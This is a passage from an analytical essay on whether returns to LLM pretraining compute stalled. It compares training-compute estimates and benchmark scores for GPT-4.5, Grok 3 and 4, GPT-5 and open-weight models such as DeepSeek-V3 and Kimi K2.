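GPT-4o is a better baseline because it had most of those improvements, but nobody outside OpenAI knows its training compute. Many observers think it was much smaller than GPT-4, and tmychow puts models of its generation at a quarter to an eighth of GPT-4's size. The gap in compute was probably smaller than the gap in size, because developers often train small models on more tokens. The true figure for GPT-4.5 is therefore likely between the last two rows, close to the trend or a little above it.

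Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so using that model avoids this problem, but the comparison then also reflects differences between the two companies' training methods. Test conditions differ too. Epoch AI measured GPT-4o at 49%, while OpenAI reported 53.6%, so comparing OpenAI's score for GPT-4.5 with Epoch AI's score for Llama probably overstates GPT-4.5's advantage by about 5 points. Correcting for this would cut the surplus from 11 points to around 6.

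Doubling the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute raises the predicted score by only 3.6 points, about as much as a score varies between repeated runs of the test. The slope of 12 is a more serious weakness in the prediction. Epoch AI notes that recent models beat older ones with the same compute, so algorithmic progress accounts for part of the scatter and perhaps part of the slope. The trend also leaves out top models whose compute is unknown, such as o1, and a straight line only approximates the S-curve that benchmark scores tend to follow.

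Tmychow's method holds more of these things constant. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their training methods should be similar, so the differences in their scores come mostly from pretraining compute. He fitted the relationship between compute and benchmark scores across the eight models, extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and concluded that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. Epoch AI's GPQA scores for two of these models allow a rough version of the same exercise. Llama 3.1 70B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 45%, and the 405B version used 3.8 × 10^25 and scored 51%. Scores therefore rose by about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extending that trend to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP gives 58%, well below GPT-4.5's 71.4%.

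This comparison doesn't remove the influence of post-training. Meta and OpenAI trained their models differently after pretraining, and OpenAI had about seven months longer to learn how to do it. Tmychow also tried starting from GPT-4 and assuming that algorithms became four times more efficient every year. Over two years that turns the tenfold increase into an effective increase of 160 times, and he got much the same result. With Epoch AI's slope the prediction would be 59%. So GPT-4.5 looks on trend if the trend includes those two years of algorithmic progress, as it should when the question is whether OpenAI got what it could have expected. A commenter on the essay pointed out that outsiders cannot separate pretraining from post-training without the base models, which OpenAI has not released.

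All of this evidence comes from GPQA, which favors large models because it rewards scientific knowledge. GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. A model could be on trend on GPQA and still disappoint programmers. But if there had been a plateau, GPT-4.5 would have scored near GPT-4o's 53.6% on GPQA, and it scored almost 18 points higher.

### Did the practical gain shrink?

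Toby Ord accepts much of this but still thinks something went wrong. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) wrote that the scaling of pretraining compute had stalled. When readers challenged this, he replied that he had no reason to think prediction error had departed from the scaling law. His claim was about how much lower error improves capability. He imagined a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become more capable in any way that mattered. Ord thinks real training data are a milder case of this, since models at GPT-4's level had already learned from most of the books ever written, and more internet forum posts would add little.

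His evidence was GPT-4.5's reception. He recalled that when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5, people were astonished and researchers had to create new benchmarks. GPT-4.5's gains covered about half of one benchmark, and reports from inside OpenAI suggested that the company was disappointed too. He also argued that if OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 all the post-training that had improved GPT-4, then the tenfold increase added little. If it did not, he wanted to know why the company put so little effort into its most expensive model. And if turning GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model would have been too slow or too costly, he considered that a defect of scaling up.

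His critics replied that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. That is useful work, so a gain there can't be dismissed as better prediction of forum posts. They thought OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning because it was a cheaper way to improve models at the time, which does not imply that pretraining had stopped improving them. One of them agreed that adding more internet text of average quality might bring diminishing practical returns, but pointed out that developers were now scaling with better data.

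The tenfold figure has the same weakness as the GPT-4 row in the trend table. GPT-4o had already scored 30.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4.5 raised that by about a quarter, to 38.0%, so most of the improvement since GPT-4 came from something other than size. If GPT-4o really was a small model, however, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 understates the value of size, because GPT-4o owed its score to better methods that could also have been applied to a large model. GPT-4.5 may not have had the full benefit of those methods. Its knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and Lambert inferred that OpenAI had finished training it long before the release. He also thought that OpenAI could do better post-training on a smaller model because of its quicker turnaround.

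Ord's comparison with the arrival of GPT-4 is stronger than a comparison with GPT-3 would be. If GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the first ChatGPT, as Lee wrote, then the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was similar in scale but impressed people much less. However, users in 2023 went straight from the first ChatGPT model to GPT-4, while users in 2025 had spent two years with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1. Some defenders of scaling argue that those intermediate models already used several times GPT-4's compute, which would make the increase users saw closer to threefold. That is possible for some competitors' models, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4o was small.

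OpenAI's neglect of GPT-4.5 is better explained by cost. Lambert thought that laboratories had scaled models slightly beyond what the chips then in use could serve, and he expected models of GPT-4.5's size to be common and fast within a year or so. If Lambert is right, Ord is correct that the model was a poor product in 2025, but OpenAI's choices are mostly evidence about its value per dollar on the hardware of the time. Users' reactions give some support to Ord's broader point that lower prediction error may add less and less usefulness. The gains on GPQA and SWE-Lancer are evidence against the idea that lower error added almost none.

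### Grok 3 at a second laboratory

Grok 3 is useful evidence because a different company, xAI, trained it on a different mixture of data. In xAI's comparison of models with reasoning turned off, it scored 75.4% on GPQA, against 53.6% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 52.2% on AIME 2024, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, against 32.3% for GPT-4o. An early version also topped Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers. Extrapolating from Llama 3.1 405B with Epoch AI's slope gives about 64% on GPQA for a model trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 3 was also above trend, with the same caveats about post-training and test conditions.

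The scores come from xAI, and it is unclear how much the version without reasoning gained from the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning version. Still, a second developer using about ten times the compute of earlier models did not hit a plateau either, despite Sutskever's worry that everybody depends on the same internet. xAI also charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price. The companies may have had very different margins, but a tenfold increase in pretraining compute evidently did not require a price as high as GPT-4.5's, since a developer can use much of the extra compute to train on more tokens instead of making the model larger.

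### Where Grok 4's compute went

Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and puts its cost at $490 million, while warning that xAI's public statements are often vague. Musk told the launch audience that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, making "100 times more training than Grok 2" (Buntz, 2025, *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*). However, Grok 4 did not have ten times as much pretraining as Grok 3.

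xAI's researchers were more precise. In the transcript of the launch in *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), one of them distinguished two kinds of training compute: the company had scaled up pretraining between Grok 2 and Grok 3, and reasoning between Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes using the full cluster of 200,000 chips for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". The Information understood the second tenfold increase as applying to reinforcement learning alone. A chart at the launch showed the two models with equal pretraining, but had no numbers on it.

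Together, the statements imply that if Grok 3's pretraining used 1 unit of compute, Grok 4 used 1 unit for pretraining and about 1 for reinforcement learning, for a total of about 2. If Grok 3 used a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 4, its total was about 1.1 units. Grok 4 therefore used about 1.8 times as much compute as Grok 3. Musk's hundredfold increase multiplies the growth in one stage by the growth in another, so it does not describe the growth in total compute.

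The split between pretraining and reinforcement learning cannot be estimated much more precisely. If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning doubled it, Grok 4 should be near 9 × 10^26, well above Epoch AI's 5 × 10^26. Part of the gap may arise because xAI counts chip time instead of FLOP. During reinforcement learning the model writes long answers, which uses the chips' arithmetic much less efficiently than reading text in pretraining, so equal chip time would mean fewer FLOP. But Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 is about what Grok 3's pretraining alone would need at half the chips' peak speed, which would leave little time for reinforcement learning. At least one of the estimates must be off, and xAI has not published the figures that would show which.

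Grok 4's scores are therefore weak evidence about returns to pretraining. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives xAI's results as 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies on a problem at once. Pretraining had not changed, so the improvement over Grok 3 came from reinforcement learning, tools and test-time compute. This is good evidence for the shift claim, at least at xAI in the first half of 2025. But xAI had not given up on pretraining. Musk said at the same launch that the company was already training its next foundation model and would finish within weeks.

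### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, when it released two smaller Llama 4 models. Behemoth was still in training, and Meta said it had 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion. Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests, and used it as a teacher for one of the smaller models. The company then postponed the release and never made the model available, so nobody outside Meta could check those scores.

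Behemoth was probably too small a scale-up to test the plateau claim, though people have cited it as a failed one. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 30 trillion tokens, about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 2.5 times GPT-4's compute and only a third more than Llama 3.1 405B's. Reaching GPT-4.5's estimated compute would have taken around 120 trillion tokens. A run of Behemoth's size could fall short of expectations because of poor data or training mistakes, and xAI had already trained Grok 3 with several times as much compute and got a better model.

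## Why GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number GPT had used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, so many people expected a very large training run, but OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It may have done so because larger runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, but it had other possible reasons, most of which have no bearing on whether scaling had hit a wall.

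### How firm the estimate is

The claim that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which calls this very likely but gives no figure for GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't published a figure either. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the sources of the training data and the use of reinforcement learning, but not the amount of compute.

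Other Epoch AI estimates allow a rough comparison of the two models. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, basing the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 40% of peak speed, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a base model like GPT-4o's and then spent as much compute again on reasoning training, the total would be between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, below the low end of the GPT-4.5 range.

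It is plausible but unconfirmed that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, inferred from the model's speed that OpenAI had started from something smaller, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. OpenAI also presented GPT-5's fast version as the successor to GPT-4o and its reasoning version as the successor to o3, and left GPT-4.5 out of the lineage. But speed depends on a model's active parameters, not on how long it was trained, so a smaller model could still have matched GPT-4.5's estimated training compute. With 100 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 350 trillion training tokens, which seems unlikely because that is more than 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

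One of Epoch AI's own figures suggests that GPT-5 may have used more compute than GPT-4.5. A mid-2025 Epoch AI list put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-5 could easily have exceeded. But when a developer reveals nothing useful, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, and in its own checks this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives too low a figure for a large model that scores like a smaller one, which may be what happened with GPT-4.5. The estimate from chips and running time is better evidence, so GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

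### Leading models stayed near GPT-4's compute

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In September 2025 Epoch AI observed that most of the best models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over the two and a half years since GPT-4's release.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Main basis |
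|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | xAI's statements |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. But the errors in estimates based on benchmark scores probably make the pattern look weaker than it was. Better training methods raise a model's scores without extra compute, so these estimates tend to overstate the compute of newer models.

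The best-performing models were often not the largest. Epoch AI cites Llama 4 Behemoth as a bigger model that didn't clearly beat its rivals, but Grok 3 is a better example because its training run was much larger. In 2024 and 2025, developers with better data and post-training could match rivals that had spent far more on compute.

### GPT-5 judged as a scale-up

Many people judged GPT-5 as the next step after GPT-3 and GPT-4. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader argued that improvements were slowing and were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases". *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* defended the model, arguing that at least two of the three main GPT-5 models were the best of their kind, but conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch and that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

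Wildeford called GPT-5 an incremental step that landed about where the trends had predicted. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributed the disappointment with GPT-5 to more frequent releases, which had already given users o1 and o3. That explanation fits the timing, but it concerns overall capability, not returns to pretraining. OpenAI had apparently not increased pretraining for GPT-5, so the model's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, is not evidence of whether a larger base model would have succeeded.

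The sceptics' better argument, like Marcus's about GPT-5's delay, is about what OpenAI chose to build. Whether choosing a smaller model counts against pretraining depends on why OpenAI chose it.

### Possible reasons for the smaller run

Epoch AI's main explanation is that post-training offered a better return on each extra unit of compute. Until the reasoning models of late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with 100 units of pretraining and 1 of post-training, tripling the post-training takes 2 more units, while tripling the pretraining takes 200. Post-training would therefore have been the better use of OpenAI's extra compute even if pretraining still worked exactly as the scaling law predicts.

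Scaling post-training could not keep taking less compute than scaling pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months if pretraining stayed the same size, and tripling either would then take the same amount. If OpenAI chose the smaller run because post-training took less compute to scale, pretraining should start growing again once the two use similar amounts.

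By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 around September 2024, about eleven months before GPT-5 came out. It could have applied its new reasoning training to GPT-4.5, which was a much larger base model than GPT-5's, but Epoch AI says this would have taken too much time and too many chips. A larger model needs more time and computing power to generate each practice attempt. Developers also have to repeat the process many times to find settings that work, and they need good problems and tests, which take time to make.

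Experiments seem to have cost OpenAI more than final training runs. Based on Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, days and rental prices, GPT-4.5's final run cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, so even the high estimate is about a quarter of that. Epoch AI expected this spending to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and it thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run took less.

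Another plausible reason is the cost of running the finished model. Wildeford counted 12 to 14 million paying users among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, so about 98% paid nothing. It would have been hard to justify giving them a default model as expensive to run as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one. If GPT-4.5 wrote some of GPT-5's training text, GPT-5's compute total would leave out some of the compute that went into it.

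A shortage of chips is the most common explanation, but it is only partly right. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run models, at the start of 2025. A 10^27 FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. At 40% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take nearly five months. One estimate put 44% of OpenAI's compute into running models for users, which would leave about 280,000 chips for research, and a single run would have used over 70% of those. Josh You thought that would be "pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 would have required about 800,000 H100s for months, more than OpenAI had. Apart from xAI's Colossus, no single site seemed large enough even for 10^27 FLOP, so other companies would have had to spread the run across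 several data centres, which is less efficient.

This explains why OpenAI didn't train a 10^27 FLOP model in 2025. But GPT-4.5 needed only 40,000 to 100,000 chips, at most a fifth of what OpenAI had a few months later, so the company could have done another run of that size. A chip shortage can only indirectly explain why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because experiments for a larger model and serving it to users would also have taken chips.

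Market pressure made all of these costs matter more. People had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Waiting another year for a larger run would have left OpenAI selling weaker products in the meantime. Transformer and Epoch AI agree closely on this account, but they are not independent, because Transformer's writer copy-edited Epoch AI's piece. The writer also disclosed that their partner works at Google DeepMind.

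The remaining possibility is that GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI. You believes the company thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as "a big disaster". Wildeford suggested that OpenAI might have decided not to build on GPT-4.5 either because it wanted speed or because the larger base model did not help. He thought the second reason would be a strong sign that scaling up pretraining no longer gave sufficient returns.

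The most informative experiment would be to give GPT-4.5 and a smaller base model the same reasoning training. A large lead for GPT-4.5 would suggest that OpenAI avoided the larger model because of cost, while a small lead would be the best evidence so far for the plateau claim. OpenAI may have run this test, but it has not published a result. Developers' choices as chips become faster and cheaper would provide weaker evidence, since a company that was only avoiding the expense should return to larger base models. For now cost is the better explanation, because GPT-4.5 did improve on GPT-4o. Disappointment with its coding could still have contributed, since it improved least in coding, where Anthropic was strongest.

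### SemiAnalysis on OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2025 the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis made a claim that seemed to support the sceptics. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that OpenAI's last successful full-scale pretraining run to be "broadly deployed" in a new frontier model was the one behind GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. (The Patel here is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

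OpenAI completed GPT-4.5's pretraining and sold the model, so the claim would be false without the words about broad deployment. It is defensible as worded because OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 as a preview and soon announced its withdrawal from the API, and GPT-5 probably had a smaller base. Patel and colleagues treated this record as a sign of a "significant technical hurdle", but it doesn't establish one, because deployment depends on price and speed as well as on whether the training worked. They cited no source for the claim, which they made to contrast OpenAI with Google in an article arguing that Google's own chips, called TPUs, were a serious rival to Nvidia's. Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs.

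The firm also did not think that scaling had ended. A year earlier, in *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) had dismissed claims that the scaling laws were dead. Together, the two articles suggest that scaling still worked but OpenAI had fallen behind at it. In *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google’s Pretraining Prowess*, Palazzolo similarly reported for The Information that Google's progress with Gemini 3 had put Altman under pressure.

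OpenAI does not seem to have answered SemiAnalysis directly, but its chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the general idea that pretraining was dead in *Latent Space*'s June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook*. He argued that people had often predicted that some bottleneck would end scaling, and that better engineering or a new idea had always removed it. In his view, the scaling laws had held for almost ten orders of magnitude and there was no reason for them to stop. Chen has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and he gave no figures for any recent run.

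His account of how OpenAI came to work on reasoning is more useful. He recalled that pretraining followed by post-training had looked very promising, and that colleagues asked why they should do something else "when you have a machine that works". If he remembers correctly, OpenAI started on reasoning while pretraining was still going well. That doesn't explain why the company put so much more compute into reasoning after GPT-4.5.

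Two former OpenAI researchers made similar arguments. Bob McGrew, Chen's predecessor as head of research, wrote that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning training reached the same stage, where each further gain needs a multiple of the previous compute. Rohan Pandey argued that data centres able to supply 100 times GPT-4's compute simply took time to build.

### Did the laboratories shift?

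The evidence from 2025 mostly supports the claim that compute would shift from pretraining to post-training and test time. Post-training compute rose from about a hundredth of pretraining compute to a comparable amount in Grok 4, at least in chip time. xAI kept pretraining compute roughly constant between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI probably cut total training compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Both companies were also selling reasoning models, which use more compute on each difficult question.

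The claim was too broad about timing, though, because xAI increased its pretraining most in the months around the November 2024 reports. It is also untested at Anthropic and Google, which do not publish how they split compute between pretraining and post-training.

Sonya Huang's stronger prediction, that the industry would move away from massive pretraining clusters, is harder to score. Companies kept building enormous data centres. In 2025 Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in them, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. But data centres can be used to train models or to serve them to users, and spending figures don't show the split. Developers did keep open the option of much larger pretraining runs.

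### The forecasts of larger runs

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that the shift would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training would soon need a lot of compute and that OpenAI was adding chips quickly. It also listed risks to the forecast, including shortages of good pretraining data and of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic checks that the model practises on. The forecast covers total training compute, so a large increase in reasoning training could make it come true even if OpenAI did not return to scaling up pretraining.

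You's forecast in Transformer was specifically about pretraining. He expected no new 10^27 FLOP pretraining run until 2027. Some people suggested that xAI had already completed one, but Transformer considered the claim dubious and noted that other estimates were nearer 10^26. He also argued that the GPT series' old pace of scaling was over. A hundredfold increase in compute every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he called unrealistic, and even a hundredfold increase every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth.

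Growth since then has been slower than either rate. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, it reported in *Our latest work* that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. At a steady threefold rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over four years. Cheaper chips or giving a single run a larger share of the budget would shorten that. Data centre size may also limit the largest runs. In a post collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, in Tennessee, before the second half of 2027.

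OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so the model's release in September 2026 did not settle the first forecast. The summaries of Epoch AI's ten most recent publications up to 3 December 2026 give no training-compute estimate for GPT-6, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although the publications include tests of the latter two. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, its largest figure for an Anthropic model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, but that total also covers experiments and serving customers.

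Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 therefore remains unscored. Rising budgets make it more likely to be right, but Epoch AI had already based the forecast on them. You's forecast has not clearly failed, and developers are so secretive that a 10^27 FLOP run could happen without outsiders being able to confirm it.

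## Open-weight models with disclosed training budgets

Developers of open-weight models often publish how many tokens they trained on, so outsiders can calculate training compute instead of guessing it from chip counts or benchmark scores. In 2025, some of these models matched or beat GPT-4.5 on tests of mathematics, science and coding, although their pretraining runs were dozens of times smaller. Either GPT-4.5's extra compute added very little, or the open-weight developers had learned to use compute much better.

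### Calculating the budgets

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the rule from the first section, pretraining took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The compute estimate is consistent with the chip time. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At full speed the chips would have performed about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies that they ran at about 34% of peak, which is typical of large runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by a similar method and concluded that DeepSeek's design is still subject to the earlier scaling laws.

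DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it is comparable with the cost of other final training runs but not with a company's annual spending.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, took slightly less compute. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion). The table shows the same calculation for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5, using figures from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) and *GLM-4.5* (Zhipu AI, 2025).

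| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Base score, MMLU-Pro | Base score, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 72B | about 18T | 7.8 × 10^24 | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 36T | 4.8 × 10^24 | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,040B | 32.6B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10^24 | 69.2% | 70.2% |
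| GLM-4.5 | 355B | 32B | 23T | 4.4 × 10^24 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | "trillions" | 2 to 4 × 10^24, from chip time | – | – |

MMLU-Pro is a set of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Kimi Team measured K2's scores and Qwen Team measured the others, but their methods seem comparable because their results for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 17 billion active parameters, differed by less than a point on these two tests. Maverick scored about 64% and 63%, close to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 scored 64.4% on MMLU-Pro under DeepSeek's own test settings, so gaps of a few points between developers' published scores mean little.

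Training compute is harder to estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives parameter counts and 2.1 million H100 hours for the larger model, but describes the amount of training data only as "trillions" of tokens. At 30 to 50% of peak speed, that chip time amounts to 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 5.1 billion active parameters would need 70 to 120 trillion tokens to use that much compute, several times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. The chips may have run much less efficiently than usual, or the hours may include reinforcement learning. Either way, pretraining probably used less compute than this estimate.

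### Finished models against GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and about 1/64 of GPT-4.5's, if GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Across Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, the GPT-4.5 ratio could be from 1/36 to 1/170. The table compares finished models. The scores for GPT-4.5, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss come from their developers, and Kimi Team published the rest.

| Model | Pretraining compute relative to GPT-4.5 | Long reasoning | GPQA | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified |
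|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1 | No | 71.4% | 36.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 1/64 | No | 68.4% | 59.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1/44 | No | 62.9% | 40.1% | 34.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 1/69 | No | 75.1% | 69.6% | 65.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 1/48 | Yes | – | 91.0% | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | about 1/70 | Brief | 67.1% | 56.3% | 47.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | about 1/70 | Yes | 80.1% | 95.8% | 62.4% |

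Kimi K2 beat GPT-4.5 on all three tests less than five months after GPT-4.5 came out, and neither model used a long reasoning stage. This counts against the view that capability depends mainly on pretraining compute. However, K2 did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at factual recall, and the next section examines whether factual recall tracks scale more closely.

Scores like these are weak evidence about returns to pretraining, because post-training and test-time compute can change them substantially. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high added 13 points on GPQA and almost 40 on AIME without changing its weights. Alibaba raised Qwen3-235B's AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1% with 170 steps of reinforcement learning on only 3,995 problems. DeepSeek-V3's GPQA score rose from 59.1% in December 2024 to 68.4% in March 2025, and most of that gain probably came from better post-training.

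A comparison of base models avoids this problem. DeepSeek tested the base versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with the same software. On a standard collection of general text, DeepSeek-V3's loss was 0.548 bits per byte and Llama's was 0.542, a difference of about 1%, although Meta had used nearly 12 times as much compute. Scaling laws describe prediction error, and by that measure DeepSeek's improvements over a model released five months earlier were equivalent to roughly ten times as much compute.

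The two base models had almost the same prediction error but very different benchmark scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6% on MATH and 64.4% on MMLU-Pro, against 49.0% and 52.8% for Llama. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which helps with such tests without making a model much better at predicting ordinary prose. This fits Ord's point that the usefulness of lower error depends on what the model is learning to predict. In a smaller DeepSeek experiment, training a small model to predict two tokens ahead instead of one left its loss at 0.729 but raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 20.7% to 26.8%.

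### How smaller runs kept up

Better training text is one explanation, and it bears on Sutskever's worry that there is only one internet. Kimi Team argued that high-quality human text was running short, so it used a language model to rewrite the best documents in different styles. In a test on an early version of K2, the team compared three ways of training the model on the same encyclopedia text about ten times. The model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, the factual-recall test, after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

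The gain is modest, and the team warned that rewriting at larger scale risks introducing errors. In the training run, it rewrote each collection at most twice. Alibaba produced text on a larger scale for Qwen3, extracting trillions of tokens from scanned documents and having earlier Qwen models write trillions more, in forms such as textbooks and code. It also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject and educational value to choose a better mixture. The shortage of text that Sutskever described was therefore not a fixed limit in 2025, though these methods may also have limits.

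Sparsity also reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, because a developer can add experts to a model without using more of them per token. Kimi Team trained small models with 8 active experts and varied the total. To match the loss of a model with 384 experts, one with 64 needed 1.69 times as much compute, and one with 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3, needed 1.15 times as much. The gains shrank as sparsity increased, and the system became more complicated to run.

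The savings are larger against dense models. Qwen Team trained a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a sparse one with about 3 billion active parameters on the same data. The dense model scored 61.0% on MMLU-Pro and the sparse one scored 61.5%, so it needed about a fifth of the compute for the same result. But GPT-4 was reportedly already a mixture of experts, so sparsity explains DeepSeek's advantage over Llama better than its advantage over GPT-4.

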